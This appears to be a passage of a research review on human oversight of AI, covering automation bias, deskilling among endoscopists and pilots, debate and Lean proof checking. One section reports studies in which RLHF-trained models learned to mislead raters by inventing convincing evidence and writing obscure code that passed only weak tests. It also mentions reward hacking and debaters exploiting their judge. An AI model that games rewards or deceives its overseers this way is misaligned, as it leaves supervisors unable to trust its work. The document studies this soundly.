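Extra effort on every case takes time, and most of it is wasted when the AI is usually right. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct effort to the doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained clinically significant errors that had been inserted deliberately.

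Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average judgement of three other LLMs. Physicians who saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the clearest evidence in this group of trials that a change to the checking procedure improves decisions when the AI is wrong. But the change gave physicians more information rather than making their task harder, so the result shows what they can do with an automated checker's help, not how well they check unaided. If three LLMs can already identify bad recommendations, it might also make sense for a hospital to have them block those recommendations before any physician sees them. The trial did not compare the warnings with blocking.

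The warnings could also create a new kind of omission error. If all the models make the same mistake, a green light on a wrong diagnosis may reassure a physician, just as the lack of a mark on a cancer seems to have reassured the radiologists.

### Checking as a job

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and people who check AI output for a living may find it harder to keep up extra effort. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI graded badly.

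Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. The team used the comments to update the assistant only once.

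The researchers then added a software filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review. This made the work more stimulating, but the tutors still doubted that it mattered. Their doubt resembles the lack of control in the helplessness experiments, though the researchers didn't measure whether the tutors became worse at spotting errors. Adding a compulsory delay to such a job makes a dull task longer and gives reviewers another reason to look for a way around it.

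### Better decisions today and skill for later

Making checking harder could improve the immediate decision, build skill for later, or both. Buçinca, Everett, Qazi and their colleagues all scored people only while the AI and the procedure were in place, so their trials can't show whether anyone's skills improved afterward. *AutoAnalysis* also doesn't estimate how much people learn or how well they keep their skills.

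The theory of desirable difficulties gives some reason to expect that people who decide before seeing an AI's answer will make better decisions and also learn. A physician who works out a diagnosis first has to recall what she knows, and the AI's answer then gives her feedback. In 2022, Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments on food choices. People who chose first and then saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but didn't learn. People who saw the recommendation and explanation before choosing didn't learn either.

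The only people who learned were those who got an explanation without a recommendation and had to reach their own conclusion. They also made better decisions than people who had no help. Perhaps people who see a recommendation just check whether it matches their choice, while those without one have to use the explanation. These were short experiments on members of the public using simulated AI, so they don't show what experienced physicians would learn over a year.

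Early reliance may also weaken later checking. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the author's own research, in which AI that gave direct answers was associated with growing reliance. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. They were less vigilant but not necessarily less skilled, since they might have spotted the same errors without the AI.

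There is some evidence that friction can reduce errors during the task itself, but hardly any that it makes people better checkers later. The one arrangement that produced learning is hard to fit into code review. An AI can give a physician the evidence for and against a diagnosis without a verdict, but an engineer who opens a pull request already has the AI's answer in front of her. The closest she could come is to write down how she would make the change, and what could go wrong with it, before she looks at the code. This is a form of deciding first, and people learned nothing from deciding first in the food experiments. But an engineer who has to explain every difference between her plan and the code might learn more than someone who only compares two answers.

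## Judging work beyond the checker's own ability

An engineer can write her own plan before reading an LLM's code only if she could have done the task herself. When the model is better at the work than she is, she is more like a student reading a solution he couldn't have produced. LLM text nearly always reads well, and she, like the student, has little independent knowledge to test it against.

The supervisor, though, only needs to detect wrong work, whereas the student has to learn to solve the problem. People can often recognise a wrong answer that they couldn't correct. For example, someone who can't finish a sudoku can still see two sevens in one row. A supervisor can also run a program, compare two independent answers, or have a second model look for errors in the first one's work. How much oversight she can still provide depends on how well these methods expose errors.

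### Training a model on people's approval

An answer's appearance becomes a worse guide to whether it is right if developers train the model to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, both earn the same reward.

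Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. One small LLM answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote Python programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Raters earned more money for correct judgments. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they approved.

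| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The second wrote tangled code that raters struggled to follow, so they relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set.

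The result for programs is less surprising given how the model was rewarded. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing tests. They used only the two simplest tests for each problem because they had seen that people mostly write simple tests, and the model learned to pass those. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the fault was in the reward.

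The raters also lacked time rather than skill. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. Either lack can leave a checker equally ignorant, but a company can fix a lack of time by paying for more hours.

The models in this experiment are now several generations old, and later researchers have tried to improve the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. The paper reports that this reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback.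 They also cite another 2026 experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit their judge. Better training can therefore reduce the problem but has not eliminated it. Supervisors also cannot count on watching the model more closely, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Non-experts with an AI to help them

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, then questioned an LLM they knew was right most of the time. In a second study, 106 freelancers read a model's answer to each of 48 questions and researched it online for about 20 minutes.

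Carro and colleagues had people judge claims about little-known technologies. Some read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three short turns. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people fact-check sentences written by Gemini. In the version that worked best, an AI system gave them search results and quotations but no verdict. The table covers only the sentences for which this system's confidence was lowest.

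| Help | Without it | With it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia, conversation with an LLM | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Recchia, an LLM's answer as well as online research | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Carro, one AI adviser | 51% | 49% | – |
| Carro, debate | 41% | 58% | – |
| Jain, evidence gathered by an AI | 69% | 73% | 60% |

The people who questioned an LLM gained 16 points, but they would have done better by accepting its answer every time. An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had a more hopeful result. People working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that this was probably partly because participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything its supervisor knows.

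Questioning the model exposed some errors. In 72 cases, people reached the right answer although the model had originally got the question wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. People were also more accurate on questions the model had got wrong if they first read its arguments for both answers. But if a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other, people have fewer contradictions to find.

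Online research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any detail as support for the conclusion. The 73% in the second row comes from ten people who researched the questions without AI, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison, but the result gives no sign that seeing the model's answer helped.

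Debate seems to have produced the largest gain, but the group started at 41%, which is worse than tossing a coin, and finished at 58%, which is only slightly better. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, so the 95% interval around the final score runs from roughly 47% to 67%. The debate group started ten points below the single-adviser group and finished nine points above it, but chance alone could explain a nine-point difference between groups of this size. Two more groups, who read debates before discussing them, gained 11 and 4 points, though neither gain was statistically significant. Debate probably helps people somewhat, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

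Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also informative, since judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right three-quarters of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. A supervisor could act on the confident judgments and send the rest to someone else.

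Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gives mixed results. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. After a debate, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

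### Giving people only the doubtful cases

The fact-checking experiment is the most encouraging, because Jain and colleagues divided the work instead of having people check everything. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and a typical rater 75.1%. But the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was least sure about. On those, the majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time without help and 84.5% with the AI's evidence. If people handle only those sentences, the gain in overall accuracy is

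share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

which is 280/1,918 × (84.5 − 60.5), or about 3.5 points. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, although people checked only about 15% of the sentences. The method relies on the AI being unsure where it is likely to be wrong, because nobody looks at a confident mistake.

When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong, much as the radiologists did with wrong suggestions. Seeing evidence without a verdict helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

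These benefits faded with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% without help on the full set, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and their accuracy fell when they saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence. This resembles the expertise reversal effect. The raters' higher unaided accuracy also suggests that people get better at checking with practice, although some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

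Another way to use AI is to have it write a critique and let a person decide. In an early test summarised by Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT from 2024 did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a newer test without human judges, in which Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't count false alarms, so it is unclear how many mistaken criticisms a person would have to reject.

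Showing reviewers the same critique may also make them less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored them, though four people are too few to establish that. If it did, a company that shows one critique to four reviewers gets much less than four independent opinions.

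### Letting AI make the judgment

If people add little to a model's judgment, a company may prefer to let AI do the judging. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested AI judgment on AI safety research, where an AI that could judge proposals might take over part of the researchers' work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then selected 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

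Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and the other two scored near chance, so none came close to the researchers' 77%.

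Baig and colleagues identified some reasons for the failures. The models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Their judgments also changed when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order, and in some cases the stated probabilities shifted by 25 percentage points.

But the human standard is weak too. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection of confident scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor Fable 5 had enough to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had written little and couldn't search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could in principle be right.

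AI does much better on tasks where measured results determine success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models designed experiments for fixed research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Anthropic reports that AI agents working on deception in language models found a method that outperformed experienced researchers' ideas on safety benchmarks.

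Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI than working out how to do it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. It is hard to know how much of this is a real weakness and how much is taste, because there is no agreed measure of a good question. A supervisor has more reason to hand over judgments that later results will test, since she will at least find out if the AI was wrong.

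### Work that a machine can check

In mathematics, a program can do most of the checking. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, regardless of whether a professor or an LLM wrote it, how well it reads, or whether any person could follow it. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a Lean proof made with Claude. Once Lean has accepted a proof, mathematicians who could never have found it can rely on it without reading every step.

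They still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose someone writes this in Lean but forgets the word "positive". The statement is now false, because a = 0 and b = c = 1 satisfy the equation, so Lean will never accept a proof of it. That mistake costs time but fools nobody.

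Suppose they accidentally require n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such n exists, so the statement is trivially true and an LLM can prove it in a line or two. Lean will accept the proof, which is valid but irrelevant to Fermat's Last Theorem. Mistakes are dangerous when they make a statement easier to prove than the claim people care about.

Such mistakes can also come from definitions. Lean's standard library sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0, and for the counting numbers it sets 3 − 5 equal to 0. A checker who doesn't know these conventions can misread a formula that relies on them. She has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and make sure that the proof doesn't assume anything extra. She can test an unfamiliar definition by proving simple facts that ought to follow from it. This takes a good understanding of the claim, but far less work than finding the proof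 or following every step. An LLM's plain-English summary of the statement is no substitute for reading it, because she would again be trusting fluent prose.

The same method works for some software. Wen's raters tried programs on a few inputs, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. But someone has to state formally what the program should do, and nobody knows how to write that kind of specification for most of what people ask of LLMs, such as a sound legal strategy or a research proposal worth a year's work.

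Even a simple specification can leave something out. Suppose the engineer asks for a program that sorts a list of customers, and an LLM proves that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that condition. The specification should also require the output to contain the same customers as the input, but because the proof is correct, she can find this gap only by thinking about what she wanted.

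## Records from medicine, aviation, software and study platforms

An engineer who reviews a specification needs to know what the program ought to do, and she probably learned that by writing similar programs herself. It is unclear whether she would still know after five years of letting machines write them. Most of the experiments on professionals lasted a few hours, and even the patent lawyers' trial ended after three months. Hospitals, airlines and software companies have records that cover longer periods, but usually nobody randomised who got the automation and when, so a change in performance after a new tool arrives may have another cause.

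### Skills that automation leaves unused

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines what happens to industrial plant operators when a computer controls the process. The operators have to watch the computer and take over if it fails, but they no longer control the process by hand, which is how they learned to do it. When they do take over, the plant is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than an ordinary shift used to require. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day still had skills from years of manual work, which later generations would lack.

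In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 articles on how well people keep skills they don't use. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that people lost cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. Checking an LLM's work is a cognitive task that demands accuracy. But many of the people studied had only recently learned the task, and an engineer with twenty years' experience may forget more slowly.

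Pilots are a better comparison because they have long experience and use automation every day. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. A supervisor of AI mostly needs thinking skills like these.

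Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did, which supports rules that require pilots and reactor operators to have practised recently. The study didn't assign recent practice at random, so pilots who had flown more recently may have differed in other ways. If the result also holds for code review, a company's most senior engineer may not be the best safeguard, because that person may have gone longest without writing code.

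Office workers can lose routine skills too. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years. When the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several of their routine tasks, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

People may not notice such a loss. In a theoretical article with no new measurements, Macnamara and colleagues (2024) argue that AI assistance could make experts' skills decay faster and also hide the decay, because their work with the AI's help remains good. In a survey that Lenharo reports, 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but a doctor who worries about this may still be unable to tell whether she has lost any.

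Automation doesn't always leave people worse at working alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study of call-centre staff who had used an AI assistant and still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. Yao also cites a study in which chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, although the very best players gained nothing. Yao attributes these gains to the fact that a chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still do their own thinking.

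### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

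*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. It switched on for some days and off for others on a random schedule, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4%. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

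The doctors don't seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers, compared with six before. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that the additional adenomas the doctors missed were mostly less advanced.

The random schedule allows a fair comparison between days with and without AI. But the 6-point drop is a difference between two periods that also differed in other ways, so that finding is observational.

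### Why detection may have fallen

One difference was that the centres examined more people from their waiting lists after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons that adjusting for age and sex would miss. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

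In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been rushed or tired, since the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled. This is possible, but their total workload may not have risen as much. The study counted diagnostic colonoscopies, and many of the additional ones presumably replaced screening examinations that had stopped. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel would help settle the question, but Budzyń and colleagues had none.

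On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a higher rate than on days without AI but lower than before AI arrived. A trial of the same device had found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors had kept their skill and the patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been around 34%. So something probably lowered detection on both kinds of day. The cause could be a change in the patients or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

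The drop was also very uneven. The five women among the endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, because a group that does unusually well for three months will usually do less well in the next three. It can explain the overall drop only if the endoscopists as a whole were lucky in the first period. Because only 19 people did all the examinations, the published interval is probably too narrow.

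Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less actively on a day when no marks appear. She would still have the skill, and could start using it again much faster than she could relearn it.

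Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors using AI may put less effort into watching each frame and more into exposing the whole bowel surface. That would be harmless as long as the AI works, but the Polish records contain no evidence that doctors got better at anything else. Budzyń and his co-authors replied to critics that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, which trials should now test.

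### Later results from Norway and Japan

The closest follow-up so far is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

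| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The last column means different things in the two countries because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people no longer have the AI.

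The Norwegian results don't rule out a loss among experienced doctors. The 95% interval for their change includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The study would also have missed a drop in detection of adenomas smaller than 5 mm. Since AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, they may never have come to rely on it.

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their rate afterwards was no higher than before once the analysis allowed for which doctor did each examination. The group's unadjusted average rose because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did very few examinations in the last phase. All seven were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an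 initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six people.

Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, so the doctors worked with and without it during the same period, as in Poland. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas at the start. This counts against the idea that skill declines whenever doctors alternate between working with and without AI. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could offset some loss.

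An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the Japanese result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also wrongly describes the Polish drop as largest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors were highly experienced.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different worry, that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In the study, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, along with more large adenomas. However, a cancer is usually easier to see than a tiny polyp, so the rooms without AI may instead have had more patients with cancer, even though the groups appeared well matched.

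Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely, at least over a few years, but a smaller or temporary loss remains plausible. Marking polyps is a narrow kind of help, since the doctor still steers the camera and sees every image. An engineer who has an LLM write whole programs gives up much more of the work, so she could lose more skill.

### Students and competitive programmers

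For people who are still learning, the largest study is by Rismanchian and colleagues, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). It covers ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. The records don't show who used a chatbot, so the researchers compared maths problems that students can easily hand to AI with problems that they can't. In simplified form:

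effect of AI on study time ≈ change on AI-susceptible problems − change on AI-resistant problems

For example, suppose students used to spend five minutes on both kinds of problem, and now spend three on the susceptible ones and four and a half on the others. The half-minute drop on the others can't be due to AI, so we subtract it from the two-minute drop on the susceptible ones and estimate that AI reduced the time by one and a half minutes. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both kinds equally, such as a pandemic or a faster website.

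Across 3.2 million interactions, students spent much less time on the AI-susceptible problems after ChatGPT came out. The study also covered 12.2 million response times from placement tests. The drop did not appear when someone supervised the test, so it is hard to explain except by students using AI when they could.

The study also measured what students remembered. According to Fan's summary, their scores fell on later supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. A school that saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were learning more. A company could make the same mistake if it judges its reviewers' ability by how well they work with AI.

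Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI either, so he looked for three signs of it in how people practised. They got problems right first time more often, needed fewer tries to solve each one, and less often resubmitted a quick fix. Practice shifted in this direction over the years when AI coding tools appeared, but the shift didn't closely match the timing of either GitHub Copilot's or ChatGPT's release, so some of it may have nothing to do with AI.

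Most users in the study had no recorded place in two elite contests that ban AI. Among these users, those whose practice pattern was one standard deviation closer to AI-style practice gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached the elite contests, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. In one of the contests, newer entrants who had shifted further towards AI-style practice were on teams that scored slightly higher, though this evidence is weak (p = 0.055).

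Yao suggests that some people use AI to replace practice and others use it to support practice, and that contests without AI mostly admit the second group. That fits the results, but it also means that elite programmers' results can't show that AI is safe for talented people, because anyone whose skills had suffered too much would have failed to qualify and been left out of the comparison.

The ratings are also an imperfect measure of skill. They compare users with one another, so they would barely change if everyone learned less. The website doesn't supervise its contests, so people may have used AI there too, which would hide some of the harm. The true effect could therefore be larger than the 6% difference, or smaller if less committed programmers tend to choose AI-style practice.

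Anthropic's analysis of student conversations shows what students ask a chatbot to do, but not what they learn. The company started with a million conversations from users with university email addresses and kept 574,740 academic ones from an 18-day period, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Fan reports that in about 47% of them, students gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion. Students most often asked for help creating (39.8%) or analysing (30.2%) something, which educators usually consider harder than remembering facts.

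As in the student trials, researchers can't tell from the way students used the chatbot how much thinking the students did themselves. Computer science students also made up 38.6% of the users, though only 5.4% of US students study the subject. Fan proposes linking students' conversations, with their consent, to their results on later tests without AI, so that researchers can see which ways of using a chatbot lead to learning.

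### Programmers who supervise AI agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise AI agents, including its programming tool Claude Code. By default, the tool asked users to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and people with 750 or more did it over 40% of the time, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

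One would expect both less approval and more interruption if people stop checking each step and start watching for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the change roughly this way.

Other explanations are less flattering to users. Some of the rise in interruptions may follow directly from the change in settings, because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and needs to interrupt only after switching to automatic approval. Users may also interrupt to add a detail they forgot, not because the agent has made a mistake. People who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

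The study, as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces it, also says that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the default to their preferences as they get to know the tool. Anthropic has since made a form of automatic approval the default on several plans. Future records will therefore be a weaker measure of users' trust in the tool, because many users will never have changed the setting.

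To judge oversight, one would need to know

share of errors caught = errors caught / errors made

and the usage figures contain neither number. Suppose two engineers each interrupt an agent in nine turns out of a hundred. The first agent made ten mistakes, and its engineer stopped nine of them. The second made thirty, and its engineer stopped three and interrupted six times for no good reason. The first caught 90% of the errors and the second 10%, but both have an interruption rate of 9%.

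High approval rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. It also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 3% of requests deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

A company could find out more by planting known mistakes in a safe copy of its software and recording how many its engineers catch. It could randomly assign some engineers to approve each step and others only to watch. It would also have to repeat the test without AI help, because otherwise it would measure only how well the engineers and their tools perform together.

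### Losing a skill, relearning it and never having it

The evidence on how fast professionals lose skills is inconsistent. The Polish doctors seemed to get worse within three months, the Japanese doctors didn't get worse in three years, and the accountants had forgotten routine tasks after a decade. This may be partly because the doctors still did some examinations alone, while the accountants had left those tasks to the software. A quick drop may also reflect less effort or attention, with forgetting coming later.

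Greengrass suggests that how fast people relearn a skill can show whether they ever had it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, measured the time that relearning saves:

savings = (time to learn at first − time to relearn) / time to learn at first

An engineer who needed 40 hours to learn a programming library and 10 to relearn it years later has savings of 75%. Someone who had only used it through an LLM would probably need close to the full 40 hours. An organisation that wants to know how quickly its reviewers could take over from a failed AI should therefore measure how fast they improve with practice as well as how they perform on the first day.

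For most professional skills, nobody knows how long this would take. Gan and Gan point out that existing evidence doesn't show how much training people need to regain the ability to detect errors without automation. The Norwegian study can't show this either, because its experienced doctors had no clear loss to recover from.

People who never learned a skill are harder to spot in the records than people who have lost one. The Polish centres could see a drop because they had three months of results from before they started using AI. A doctor who trains with AI from her first day has no such results, and her unaided ability can be poor without ever having fallen. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research. To find out what these trainees can do alone, a hospital would have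 to test them without AI and compare them with doctors who trained before it was common, allowing for differences in experience.

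## Deciding when to keep or reduce human checking

A hospital that tests its trainees without AI still has to decide what score is good enough and whether people who reach it should keep checking every case. That depends on how much a human check improves today's work and on whether anyone could still do the check if the AI failed. Even a check that adds almost nothing on an ordinary day may be the only one left when the software breaks down.

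### How a better checker can weaken its backup

Gan and Gan modelled this problem with an organisation that relies on its staff and an automated checker to find errors. The checker sometimes breaks down, and the staff lose part of their skill each period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation also pays for the harm from every error that gets through, and it chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost. The table shows what three such organisations do after their checker has worked for a long time.

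| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with made-up parameters. The 75.0% and the 21.5% are for different organisations, so the difference between them is not a drop within one organisation.

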